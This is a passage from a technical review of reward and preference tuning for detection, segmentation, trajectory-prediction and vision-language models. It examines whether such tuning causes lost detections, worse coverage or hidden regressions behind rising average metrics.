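| Pinto and colleagues | Rule close to the test metric | Detector and panoptic model that write tokens | Same model before tuning | Nothing |
| Luo and colleagues | Hand-written heuristics | LiDAR detector | Same model before tuning | Distance |
| *Visual-RFT* | Overlap with labels | Vision-language model | Same model before tuning | Object class |
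| Rahimi and Alahi | People | Trajectory predictor | Same model before tuning | Hard scenes |
| Konwer and colleagues | Program that rates masks | Medical segmentation model | Same model before the preference stage | Dataset |
| *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* | Program that picks the better mask | 11 medical segmentation networks | Apparently, equally long supervised training | Dataset |
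| Jang and colleagues | Oracle | Open-vocabulary segmentation models | Same model before adaptation | Subject area |

### What a higher average can hide

Pinto and colleagues trained a detector on labelled photographs, finishing with COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They then tuned it for 100,000 steps with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. Their first reward was the number of labelled objects the detector found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Average recall rose from 54.4% to 68.4%. A second reward, designed to raise mAP, also depended on how tightly the boxes fitted and how common each class was. A separate loss taught the model to set its confidence scores. With this reward and loss, mAP rose from 39.2 to 54.3 and average recall from 54.4% to 67.2%.

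These figures put only loose limits on what the detector lost. Any lost objects must be among the 32.8% it missed after the second kind of tuning. It may therefore have lost nothing and gained 12.8% of the objects, or lost 32.8% and gained 45.6%. (Average recall is a mean over classes and several IoU thresholds, but the same limits hold for the average share lost.) A loss near the upper limit is very unlikely in a model that started from the same weights, but the published averages are consistent with a negative flip rate of either 1% or 10%. Similar limits can't be calculated from mAP, because it also depends on false alarms and on how the boxes rank.

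The recall figure has a second weakness. The first reward does not penalize boxes around empty road. The model writes up to 600 tokens and each box takes six, so it can return 100 boxes per image, and average recall counts an object as found even if only the least confident of the 100 matches it. A carmaker that discards low-confidence boxes would lose that detection. The paper does not report mAP for the recall-tuned detector, so the effect of the tuning on false alarms is unknown.

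For panoptic segmentation, the reward itself gives the model a reason to drop some correct detections. It adds up the IoUs of matched regions and subtracts 0.3 for each predicted region that matches nothing. Suppose a small, blurred region would have an IoU of 0.75 if it turned out to be a real object. Drawing it pays only if

0.75 × p > 0.3 × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a match. That requires p to be above about 29%. A model that followed this rule perfectly would stop drawing regions that are right one time in four, and would lose the real objects among them.

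Panoptic quality, the usual summary score for this task, rose from 43.1 to 46.1. On visual inspection, Pinto and colleagues found that the tuned model was better at avoiding incoherent predictions, especially for small objects. They wanted this improvement, but any loss of correct earlier detections would also occur among the removed regions, and they didn't count how many of those were correct.

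They did plot reward and test metric together during training to check whether the model was raising its reward at the expense of the metric. The two rose together, so it was not. They also saw no need for a penalty to keep the model near its starting point, which they attribute partly to good initial training. Both observations concern only average results.

### Gains at every distance, and a collapse

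The LiDAR study breaks its results down further, by distance. Distance is a reasonable measure of difficulty because distant objects reflect fewer laser points than nearby ones, which makes them harder to detect.

Luo and colleagues started from scans of streets that a car had driven several times. Laser points that recur on every pass probably belong to buildings or the ground, and points that appear on only some passes probably belong to something that moves. Clusters of the second kind served as rough labels for a first detector, which became the reference model. Each tuning step then worked as follows:

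1. The detector proposes boxes for one scan.
2. A program samples from those boxes, 200 in the main setting, and randomly changes their position, size and angle.
3. The reward function scores the original and the altered boxes.
4. Where boxes overlap, the program keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It discards the lowest-scoring part of what remains, and the detector takes one ordinary training step with the rest as its targets.

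Earlier detections have some protection because the original boxes are scored against the altered ones. A good box remains a target unless it is discarded or a higher-scoring box replaces it. A correct box that the heuristics score badly, such as one around an unusual vehicle, lacks this protection.

On Lyft, a driving dataset with 4,901 test scans, Luo and colleagues found gains in every distance band:

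| Distance | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 44.1 | 61.4 |
| 30–50 m | 21.1 | 45.1 |
| 50–80 m | 1.2 | 21.7 |
| All | 23.9 | 45.3 |

These scores require an IoU of 0.5, but every distance band also rose when the requirement was 0.7. So the detector did not get worse at finding nearby objects as it got better at finding distant ones, at least on average. But the reference model scored only 23.9, while the same kind of detector trained on Lyft's human labels scored 60.4, so the reference model had much more to gain than to lose. The result is weaker evidence about a carmaker's detector that already finds 90% of pedestrians.

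The study also shows how easily this kind of tuning can destroy what a detector could do. Luo and colleagues repeated the tuning with parts of the method removed or changed:

| Version | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 23.9 | 10.5 |
| Full method, 30 epochs | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| No reward for typical size | 22.4 | 3.2 |
| No reward for edges near the laser points | 0.0 | 0.0 |
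| No filter for implausible boxes | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random changes twice as large | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| No random changes, 60 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All five altered versions ended below the detector they started from. A detector can score zero and still respond to cars. Without the size reward, for instance, it still placed boxes but got their dimensions wrong, which is why the score fell much further at the stricter IoU. That is still a serious loss if a planner uses the boxes to work out where a truck ends.

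Self-training, in which the detector's own boxes become its next labels, could also leave the detector worse than before. On a second dataset, Ithaca365, the reference model's mAP was 7.7. Self-training raised it to 12.4 after 30 epochs, but by 300 epochs it had fallen to 6.8, and mAP within 30 metres had dropped from 18.7 to 16.3. With an earlier method that filters the self-generated labels, mAP fell to 3.7 after 30 epochs but reached 27.1 after 300. Reward tuning reached 35.1 in 30 epochs. Whether a developer sees a loss can therefore depend on when training stops.

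The results by class are less useful for measuring retention. The detector doesn't name classes, so Luo and colleagues assigned each box to a class by its size. Reward tuning beat both self-training methods on every class, but this result doesn't compare the tuned detector with the detector before tuning.

### Classes outside the tuning set

*Visual-RFT* tested whether tuning on some classes makes a model forget others. It used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that writes its boxes as text, and tuned it on ten COCO images for each of 48 classes. The tuning used GRPO with a KL penalty and a reward for overlap with the labeled boxes. The test included 17 classes missing from the tuning data, where such forgetting should show up.

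| Model and classes | mAP before | After SFT | After reward tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, tuned classes | 5.6 | 12.4 | 20.3 |
| 2B, other classes | 9.6 | 16.7 | 27.9 |
| 7B, tuned classes | 17.6 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| 7B, other classes | 25.0 | 26.9 | 32.3 |

The model comes in two sizes, 2B and 7B, with roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters. The other classes improved even more than the tuned ones, so these results show no forgetting. But the starting scores were low for detection, and a model can raise such scores by learning to meet the test's requirements, such as returning a box for every instance and giving sensible confidence values. That would help all classes, which would explain the large gains in classes absent from the tuning data. Gains of this kind wouldn't show that a model already good at detection keeps its abilities.

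In a smaller experiment, reward tuning on four images for each of eight COCO classes raised the 2B model's average from 19.6 to 40.6. Every class improved, with gains ranging from 10 points for beds to 33 for toilets. SFT on one image per class left the average almost unchanged at 19.5, because gains for beds, trains, toilets and dogs offset losses in the other four classes. Fire hydrants fell from 25.8 to 23.1 and cats from 29.9 to 28.0, with smaller drops for buses and stop signs.

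SFT also did worse than reward tuning in two other tests. In one, the model had to find the object that answers an indirect question, such as what a swimmer should wear to see underwater. After SFT on 239 images, the 7B model's mean IoU on the test set fell from 40.4 to 39.1, while reward tuning raised it to 43.9. In the other, a classification test, the model learned flower species from two images per species and then had to identify pet breeds. SFT on flowers pushed accuracy on pets well below the untuned model's, but reward tuning did not. This is the study's most direct test of forgetting, but both tasks involve fine-grained naming, so the result is little evidence about other skills, such as counting or reading text.

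The gains are somewhat surprising, because averaging IoU over the returned boxes can reward a model for missing people. In a street scene with three people, a model that returns one box with an IoU of 0.9 gets an IoU reward of 0.9. If it also finds the other two people, with IoUs of 0.7 and 0.6, the reward drops to about 0.73. With equal confidence on all three boxes, the rest of the reward stays the same, so the model gets a higher reward by reporting only the easiest person. mAP penalizes missed people and still rose, so this incentive did not dominate overall. It may have mattered more in crowded scenes, but the study doesn't report results by the number of objects in an image.

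### Real preferences, but about movement

Among studies that use human preferences, Rahimi and Alahi's comes closest to this question. They tuned AutoBots, a model that uses a map and the recent movements of road users to predict ten possible paths for a vehicle. For about 1,500 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, annotators compared ten paths from AutoBots with ten from another model and chose the set that seemed more diverse while still obeying the rules of the road. Each choice took about 20 seconds, so judging every scene once would take just over eight hours.

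All the scenes were failures, meaning that at least one model's best path out of ten ended more than 5 metres from the vehicle's true position. The researchers trained a reward model on the choices and used it to tune AutoBots. They then compared the tuned and original versions on the full validation set and on its hard scenes, where the original had missed by more than 5 metres.

| Error in metres | Full set, before | Full set, after | Hard scenes, before | Hard scenes, after |
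|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best path, final position | 1.68 | 1.68 | 9.28 | 8.63 |
| Best path, average over time | 1.029 | 1.025 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

Rahimi and Alahi write that all metrics improved, but the final-position error on the full set did not change. The full set includes the hard scenes, so if those improved by 0.65 metres, the remaining scenes must have got slightly worse, unless the hard scenes make up less than about 1.6% of the set and rounding hides their effect.

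The paper doesn't give the share of scenes on which AutoBots fails. The 1,500 failures are just under 4% of nuScenes' roughly 40,000 scenes, but they include failures of either model, so 3% is plausible for AutoBots alone. At 3%, the final-position error on the other scenes would have grown by 1 to 3 centimetres. The error averaged over time shows no such increase, because its small overall fall is about what the hard scenes alone would produce. The average effect on easier scenes is therefore probably tiny, though some could have become much worse while others improved.

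Human preferences also may not have produced the gain. The researchers picked the hard scenes by the original model's failures, which favours almost any changed model. The two more accurate reward models also received the distance between each predicted path and the vehicle's real one, so tuning on either could reduce the error directly, whatever the annotators preferred. The reward model without these hand-made inputs predicted the annotators' choices only 69% of the time, compared with 80% for the best one. The method includes a KL penalty, but the loss given for the experiment contains only the reward, so it isn't clear whether anything kept the model close to its starting point.

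### Segmentation with a simulated annotator

Preference tuning appeals to medical imaging researchers because an expert can choose between two outlines of an organ much faster than they can draw one. Studies so far have mostly simulated the expert's choice.

Konwer and colleagues first trained SAM-Med2D, a medical version of a general-purpose segmentation model, on the labelled tenth of each dataset. For further images, the model predicted each pixel's probability of belonging to the target, and they applied thresholds of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to produce four masks. A "virtual annotator" rated or ranked the masks by their overlap (IoU) with the true outline, and a variant of DPO trained the model to favour the better ones. The training loss did not use the true outline directly, but every rating or ranking depended on it.

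With preferences on another tenth of the images, the average Dice score rose in all three datasets. (Dice is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas.)

| Dataset | Before preference stage | After | SFT on both tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, chest X-ray | 75.60 | 78.87 | 79.13 |
| Breast tumours, ultrasound | 73.62 | 75.88 | 81.38 |
| 15 abdominal organs, CT | 74.77 | 77.69 | 79.20 |

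The last row is a mean over 15 organs, so the score for one organ could have fallen by 20 points even though the mean rose by 2.92.

How the program makes the masks also limits what the preferences can teach. All four masks come from the same probability map, so each stricter mask lies inside the looser ones. If the model gives every pixel of a small tumour a probability below 0.3, all four masks omit it and no choice among them can reward finding it. The preferences mainly move the edges of regions the model already detects. *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* found that most variation between such masks occurs near boundaries. Its method, MAPO, produces alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, which changes larger areas. With one standard network on images of bowel polyps, this gave a Dice score of 74.1, compared with 68.4 when the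 alternatives came from cut-offs.

MAPO's results cover many more models. The 2D tests combined seven networks with five datasets, and the Dice score rose in 33 of 35 cases. In 3D, it rose in 11 of 12. The three falls were between 0.35 and 1.74 points. The largest was in polyp outlining, where the only network that was already good at the task fell from 90.78 to 89.04. The other six started between 50.9 and 75.2, and all improved. One case is weak evidence, but it matters more for retention than the other six because those networks had much less to lose.

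Dice can also rise while the predicted outline gets worse. On lung scans, one 3D network's Dice score rose from 96.47 to 97.01, but the average distance between its predicted surface and the true one rose from 1.32 to 4.26. A few stray voxels far from the lung could explain this, because they add little volume but can raise the average distance a lot.

In MAPO, the tuned 2D networks had 100 epochs of supervised training and then 200 with preferences, and the networks they were compared with apparently trained for equally long without preferences. This is a good test of whether preferences add anything to more supervised training, but it doesn't show what abilities, if any, each network lost between epochs 100 and 300. The preference stage also kept the ordinary supervised loss on the true masks, which probably helped preserve earlier abilities, so the results may not carry over to tuning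 on preferences alone.

The newest of these studies, by Jang and colleagues, directly addresses unwanted changes. It adapts models that segment whatever classes the user names in words, even classes absent from training. These models can give different results for the same image and class name if the wording around the name changes. The method tries 14 wordings, finds the region where the results disagree most, and obtains a judgment of which of two versions is better there. It then updates the model with a single DPO-style step based on that judgment. Each class counts equally within the region, so a large field can't outweigh a small object.

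A preference about one region doesn't constrain predictions in the rest of the image, so the update could change them in unintended ways. To prevent this, the method adds a term that pulls the losing version towards the winning one outside the region, wherever the winner is confident. But the oracle judged the winner only inside the region, so if the winner confidently misses a small object elsewhere, the term trains the losing version to miss it too. Because the term uses the winner's current output as its target rather than the reference model's, it limits disagreement between wordings more than it protects earlier detections.

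Jang and colleagues report consistent gains across specialised subjects such as medical scans and satellite images, even with noisy preferences. They adapt the model on each dataset's training split and test it on the held-out split, which measures how well the model learns the new subject. It would take a separate test to show whether a model adapted to satellite images still segments street scenes as well as before.

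### Why human comparisons might turn out differently

All the detection rewards and simulated annotators described above favour agreement with the true objects, though some do so only roughly. None penalises a correct box for being untidy, as a human annotator might. Good results with label-based rewards therefore can't rule out losses from tuning on human preferences. The one study that used human choices collected them on the diversity of predicted paths, where preference and accuracy don't conflict in the same way.

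The time Rahimi and Alahi report per choice suggests that a small version of the missing experiment could collect 1,500 comparisons in a few working days, though judging a crowded scene box by box would take longer than comparing paths. Counting the lost detections would take no further annotation, because a team that has tuned a detector on COCO already has both versions of the model and a labelled test set.

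## What happens when a model is tuned only on its hardest scenes?

The carmaker in the running example tunes its detector only on night scenes, where it does badly. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a segmentation model. They used reinforcement learning to train it on crowded images and on phrases it had got wrong, then compared it with the reference model on both easy and hard requests. The training signal was a verifiable reward, so the results can't show what training on human preferences would have done.

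### The model, the data and the reward

The model, Falcon Perception, has 0.6 billion parameters. It takes an image and a phrase such as "red car" and outlines every object that fits the phrase. It builds its answer in a fixed order:

1. It outputs a marker meaning "object found" or "no object found". After "no object found", the answer ends.
2. For the first object, it chooses the position of the centre, with 1,024 possible values in each direction.
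3. It chooses the object's width and height in the same way.
4. A separate part of the network computes the object's mask, and the model moves on to the next object or stops.

The first three steps use probabilities, so the model can produce several different lists for one image, as GRPO requires. During training, the researchers sampled the markers and the centres but always took the most likely size. They left the part that draws the masks unchanged.

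The training data came from two hard sets. One contained 2,500 crowded images, chosen with the aim of including scenes with more than 200 objects. Falcon Perception labelled these images, and human annotators corrected its labels by removing duplicates, splitting merged objects and adding missed ones.

For the other set, the researchers ran the model on 200,000 pairs of images and phrases, recording its most likely answer and a set of eight samples for each. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judged the answers. The researchers kept about 11,000 pairs for which the most likely answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, and used the sample GPT-5 preferred as the label. They discarded every pair the model already got right on its first answer. So for most of the training examples, the "known answer" is one that another AI model picked, although the reward itself is a fixed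 rule:

reward = −(missed objects + 0.3 × false alarms)

Boxes match people one to one at an IoU above 0.5, so a second box on the same person counts as a false alarm. Suppose an image shows 300 people and the model produces three lists of boxes. The first finds 250 people and adds 20 false boxes, so it scores −(50 + 6) = −56. The second stops after 200 correct boxes and scores −100. The third finds 250 people but draws 100 of them twice, so it scores −(50 + 30) = −80. Training on these three as a group makes the first list more likely and the other two less likely.

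The low weight on false alarms encourages the model to include doubtful objects. By the same reasoning as for the panoptic reward of Pinto and colleagues, an extra box raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 23% chance of matching an object the model would otherwise miss.

The training objective had no term to keep the model near its starting point. The researchers tried a KL penalty but left it out because it did not consistently raise the reward. That result does not show whether the penalty would have protected earlier abilities.

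### Easier requests

The main test set was PBench, which the same team built. *Falcon Perception* (Falcon Vision Team, 2026) describes it as about 5,000 examples at five levels, plus about 400 crowded images. The levels reflect what the phrase requires: naming a class, recognising an attribute such as colour, reading text in the image, using position, or understanding a relation such as "person holding umbrella". They aren't a strict order of difficulty, since this model scores lowest on reading text, but they don't depend on which examples the reference model failed.

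Chaybouti and colleagues also ran SFT on the same hard data, and in another version they applied reinforcement learning after that SFT. The scores in the first six rows are F1:

| | Before tuning | SFT | Reinforcement learning | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, object classes | 63.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Level 1, attributes | 63.8 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Level 2, text in the image | 38.3 | 37.6 | 40.4 | 39.1 |
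| Level 3, position | 53.4 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Level 4, relations | 49.1 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| Crowded images | 71.9 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| Masks per crowded image | 182 | 248 | 156 | 165 |
| Duplicate masks before clean-up | 35.1% | 46.4% | 3.2% | 5.1% |

With reinforcement learning alone, F1 rose at every level. It also rose in every band when the researchers grouped the test images by the number of labelled objects:

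| Labelled objects | F1 after reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 56.4 | +1.5 |
| 2–5 | 55.8 | +1.2 |
| 5–10 | 60.9 | +0.6 |
| 10–20 | 63.8 | +2.4 |
| 20–50 | 65.6 | +2.1 |
| 50–100 | 81.2 | +2.5 |
| 100–200 | 81.7 | +5.2 |
| 200–300 | 79.5 | +12.2 |
| Over 300 | 77.3 | +21.5 |

The gain grows consistently with the number of objects only from about 20 upwards, although Chaybouti and colleagues write that it grows monotonically. Below 20, the changes show no clear pattern, and the smallest gain is at 5 to 10 objects.

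The crowded training images may have protected some earlier detections. An image of 300 people contains many whom the model could already detect, and training penalizes missing one of them as much as missing a difficult one. The carmaker's night scenes would not protect the detection of pedestrians in daylight in this way.

The small gains at levels 0 and 1 are too uncertain to count as improvements. In a separate run with the same reward, the level 1 score fell from 63.8 to 63.2. The team also chose which training step to report by its average score on PBench, which favours good results on that benchmark. The untuned model's level 0 score also depends on who ran the test. *Falcon Perception* gives 65.1, above the 64.9 that Chaybouti and colleagues report after tuning. Their own rerun of the untuned model is the fairer baseline, but its score differs from the one in *Falcon Perception* by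 about as much as the gain. It is safer to conclude that tuning on hard examples caused no visible fall in these averages.

The separate run did show a slight loss in how well the masks fitted. Mean overlap between matched masks and labels fell from 77.0 to 76.5 at level 1 and from 52.0 to 51.2 at level 2, although it rose on average across the whole test set. The reward gives no credit for better fit above an IoU of 0.5, but that doesn't seem to explain the loss, because a reward that did count fit gave slightly lower figures at both levels, 76.0 and 50.9.

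All these figures are averages, and the study does not count negative flips. The team has released the weights, so anyone with a labelled test set could count the flips.

### SFT on the same data

SFT also improved the score on crowded images from 71.9 to 77.3. But scores fell by 1.1 points at level 1, 0.7 at level 2, and 0.2 at level 4, though the last drop is probably too small to matter. Reinforcement learning after SFT recovered most of the loss at level 1, bringing the score to 63.5, still slightly below the untuned model's.

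The larger problem was duplicate masks, because SFT raised their share from 35.1% to 46.4%. This made Falcon Perception more dependent on the two clean-up steps it normally uses. One removes objects whose centres are too close to an earlier one, and the other, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes masks that overlap too much. Both can delete real objects that stand close together or partly hide each other. With both steps switched off, F1 on crowded images fell from 64.9 before SFT to 62.5 after it, so SFT looks like a gain or a loss depending on whether the evaluator cleans up the output.

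Reinforcement learning cut the duplicates to about 3%, and the model scored 78.8 on crowded images without any clean-up. A straightforward explanation is that SFT trains the model to continue a correct list, so it gets no practice at dealing with its own repeated boxes. Reinforcement learning scores complete lists that the model has produced and deducts 0.3 for each repetition.

The comparison starts SFT and reinforcement learning from the same model and uses the same data, which makes it more informative than most comparisons of the two methods, but the amount of training differs. SFT made one pass over the data. Reinforcement learning used 64 prompts per step, and the reported version comes from about step 550, or roughly two and a half passes if it drew evenly on all 13,500 examples. More training therefore can't explain why SFT lost more at the easier levels. A lower learning rate might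 have reduced those losses, but the study did not test this.

Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers much less varied. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, fell by 63% for the centres of objects, compared with 4% after SFT. Chaybouti and colleagues consider this desirable because a scene has one correct set of objects. The drop could still hurt developers who draw several answers and pick the best one. The team used that method to find its 11,000 training phrases.

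The evidence about easier requests comes from this one model. The team repeated part of the experiment with a 70-million-parameter detector that writes its boxes as tokens. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, F1 with NMS rose from 44.3 to 60.8 on VisDrone, a set of drone images, and from 25.2 to 59.8 on COCO. The tuned detector no longer needed NMS on either dataset, which supports the finding about duplicates. But the original detector never ended its list of boxes by itself, so it had a lot of room to improve. The results also aren't split into easy and hard cases, so they don't show how tuning affected each.

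### Losing the ability to report that nothing is there

Every training image in the reinforcement learning stage contained the requested object. Without a correction, the model became much worse at recognising when an object was absent, while the usual F1 scores went up.

The original model had to be trained specifically to return nothing when the requested object was absent. Half of its training requests named something that was not in the image, and *Falcon Perception* reports that a version trained without such examples scored zero on a measure that combines finding objects with judging whether they are present. Some detectors learn to return nothing as a by-product of their design, because most of their candidate boxes have no object to match, but a model that writes a list has no such mechanism.

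The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the model judges presence. For each image and phrase, the model either reports the object or does not, which gives four counts. True positives (TP) are correct reports of an object, and true negatives (TN) are correct reports of absence. False positives (FP) are reports of an object that isn't there, and false negatives (FN) are images in which the model overlooks the object entirely. Then

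MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 means every judgement is correct, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every judgement is wrong. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends the MCC because a model can get a high score only by doing well on all four counts (true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives).

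The team tested presence on SA-Co, a benchmark introduced in *SAM 3* (2025) that includes many phrases for objects missing from the image. The benchmark computes MCC without regard to the quality of the masks. It measures that quality separately with positive micro-F1, which pools the matches and errors from all images that contain the requested object. Macro-F1 averages a score for each image instead. With MCC multiplied by 100, the results were:

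| | Before tuning | Reinforcement learning, no correction | Reinforcement learning, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 59.6 | 38.8 | 62.2 |
| Positive micro-F1 | 62.2 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| Macro-F1 | 67.0 | 73.3 | 68.7 |

Without the correction, MCC fell in all seven parts of the benchmark. It dropped from 58.3 to 31.8 on food and drink, and from 35.2 to 18.6 on the part with the lowest starting score. An MCC of 38.8 means the model could still tell some images with the object from some without, although Chaybouti and colleagues describe it as reporting objects indiscriminately.

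An invented example shows how F1 can rise while this happens. Suppose 100 images each contain one bicycle and another 100 contain none. Before tuning, the model reports a bicycle in 80 of the first group and outlines 72 of them correctly. After tuning, it reports a bicycle in all 200 images. Its results on the original 80 stay the same, and it correctly outlines 12 of the 20 bicycles it had missed.

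| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct masks | 72 | 84 |
| Wrong masks, images with a bicycle | 8 | 16 |
| Bicycles without a correct mask | 28 | 16 |
| F1 on images with a bicycle | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Bicycles reported in the 100 images without one | 15 | 100 |
| F1 on all 200 images | 0.74 | 0.56 |

F1 also equals twice the number of correct masks divided by the combined number of predicted masks and labelled objects. An extra guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises F1 on average when the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. That threshold was 40% here, and 60% of the extra guesses were right, so they raised F1.

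Before tuning, the MCC in this example is 0.65. After tuning, the formula gives zero divided by zero. *TRIAGE* notes that the measure may be undefined in this case, and evaluators usually record it as 0.

The macro-F1 figures are harder to interpret. *Falcon Perception* defines the measure over all images, giving 1 for a correct report of absence and 0 for a false report. Under this definition, the score in the bicycle example would fall from 0.79 to 0.42. The published score instead rose from 67.0 to 73.3, which makes more sense if the average covered only images containing the object, though Chaybouti and colleagues do not say so.

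The main measure in *SAM 3* multiplies positive micro-F1 by MCC, so it would have made the loss obvious. Multiplying the averages above gives about 37 before tuning, 26 after tuning without the correction, and 40 after tuning with it.

### How the correction works

Chaybouti and colleagues blame the loss on the "object found" marker, which they say began every response in training. They argue that the marker had a higher probability in the better responses, so rewarding those responses kept raising that probability. This can't explain the drift among responses to the same request. The model chooses the marker before it lists any objects, so the marker has the same probability in all eight responses in a group. The responses' advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the marker's probability cancel out.

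A more likely cause, if the sampling allowed it, is that some responses began with "no object found". Such a response misses every object, so it usually gets a lower reward than one that finds something, and training makes the "no object found" marker less likely. The marker would have received the highest possible reward on an image without the object, but the training set had no such images.

The correction, a stop-gradient, works under either explanation. The training program treats the probability of the marker as a constant when it calculates how to change the network, so the reward can still change how the model lists objects but no longer acts directly on the choice between "object found" and "no object found".

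That choice could still have drifted, because it depends on parts of the network that the rest of the training changes. Yet MCC ended above the untuned model's level in all seven parts of SA-Co. The average gain of 2.6 points, to 62.2, is less certain than the recovery from 38.8, because *Falcon Perception* reports 64 for the untuned model. SFT on the same images, without any examples of absent objects, lowered MCC only from 59.6 to 58.2, so the lack of such examples did not cause a large loss by itself.

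Another option would be to tune on requests for absent objects as well. The team left them out because it believes reinforcement learning can't improve a yes-or-no decision about presence by sampling. Its earlier paper, *Falcon Perception*, gives some reason to doubt this. It reports a preliminary experiment in which GRPO with the combined *SAM 3* measure as the reward raised MCC by 8 points.

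## Does preference tuning against hallucination cost vision-language models anything they could see?

Reinforcement learning without a correction made Falcon Perception report objects that weren't in the image. Vision-language models often make the same mistake when they describe pictures. They may mention a dining table because the room has a sofa, or a car because the scene is a street. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and many teams use preference tuning to reduce them.

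A model can mention fewer absent objects because it recognizes objects more accurately or because it names fewer objects overall. Suppose an image contains ten objects. Before tuning, the model names six of them and two that aren't there, so 25% of the objects it names are invented. Its coverage, the share of the objects in the image that it names, is 60%. After tuning, it names four of the six real objects and no absent ones. The invented share falls to 0%, but coverage also falls, to 40%. A paper that reported only the invented share would show a perfect result, although the model now leaves out a third of the real objects it used to name. F1, which penalizes both invented and missed objects, falls from 0.67 to 0.57.

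Shorter descriptions would produce part of this effect. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, note that hallucinations cluster towards the end of a description, so a model that stops earlier will hallucinate less even if its vision hasn't changed.

A model may leave a dog out of a description and still answer correctly when asked about it, unless safety tuning has taught it to decline such questions. An omission therefore doesn't prove that the model can't see the object, so descriptions and direct questions need separate tests.

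### How the tests count

CHAIR is the usual measure of hallucination in image descriptions. A program compares the objects mentioned in a description with those labelled in the image. The object-level score is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, and the response-level score is the share of descriptions with at least one such object. Object HalBench applies both scores to detailed descriptions of COCO photographs. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used eight prompts to make the benchmark's results more stable.

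The response-level score depends heavily on length. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a description with eight objects has a 34% chance of containing an invented object, and one with four has a 19% chance. Mentioning half as many objects therefore nearly halves the score, even if the model is no more accurate about each one.

AMBER, a benchmark with 1,004 images for description, reports coverage (the share of labelled objects a model names) as well as CHAIR (the share of the objects it names that are not in the image) and the share of responses with an invented object. Including coverage can change how models compare. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75.1% of the descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial Google model, contained an invented object, compared with 36.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much smaller open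 model. But Gemini named 78.0% of the labelled objects and LLaVA only 51.0%, and their CHAIR scores were much closer, at 9.5% and 7.8%.

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is in the image. In LLaVA-Bench, which is broader, GPT-4 grades the model's conversation, detailed descriptions and reasoning against reference answers, and scores can exceed 100.

### Human feedback in 2023

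LLaVA-RLHF applied the standard RLHF procedure to a vision-language model. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the team trained a reward model on 10,000 human-labelled preferences, gave it additional text about each image, and tuned the vision-language model with PPO. In their tests, 38.1% of LLaVA-RLHF's detailed descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 63.0% for the original LLaVA. It scored higher than the original on conversation (93.8 against 85.4) and reasoning (111.4 against 96.3), and the same on detailed description (74.3). However, LLaVA-RLHF also uses a newer language model, so these figures probably don't isolate the effect of tuning.

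In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues argue that people struggle to rank two long descriptions when each has its own errors. Instead of collecting rankings, they asked annotators to correct the false parts of 1,400 responses from Muffin, a vision-language model. The corrected version became the preferred output and the original became the rejected one. Each response had 2.65 corrected segments on average, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects. Most of the rest concerned positions, numbers and attributes. The researchers then used a variant of DPO that gives corrected words five times the weight of unchanged ones.

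These corrections keep the original and corrected outputs similar in length and content, so they shouldn't train the model to write shorter outputs. But if annotators only fix what the model wrote, the corrections don't train it to mention objects it left out.

| | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object, Object HalBench | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| Mentioned objects that are invented | 24.5% | 7.5% |
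| Responses with any false statement, human check | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-Bench, conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench, detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench, reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful. The results in their table are more mixed, with scores falling 4.4 points in detailed description and 6.1 in reasoning.

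Human preferences may not have caused either drop, because the team also stopped cropping the training images and fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a collection of questions with short answers. Training on short answers could plausibly make descriptions less detailed. A version trained on the questions but not the preferences already cut the share of responses with false statements to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. It did not reduce invented objects, so the preferences probably account for most of the reduction in those. The team didn't report LLaVA-Bench scores for this version, so the cause of the losses is unknown.

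The study also tested whether models invent objects that typically belong in a scene. In living rooms, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate was 41.8% for common objects, compared with 25.2% overall, while RLHF-V's was 8.0%, compared with 5.5%. Yu and colleagues take RLHF-V's smaller increase as a sign that it had learned where to stop generalising, but a model that mentioned fewer objects of every kind would also show a smaller increase. In street scenes, RLHF-V's rate was twice as high for common objects as overall (4.6% compared with 2.3%), while LLaVA-1.5's was about a third higher.

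### What happened to coverage

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, provide the widest comparison that includes coverage. They also introduce a method of their own, OPA-DPO, which works in four steps:

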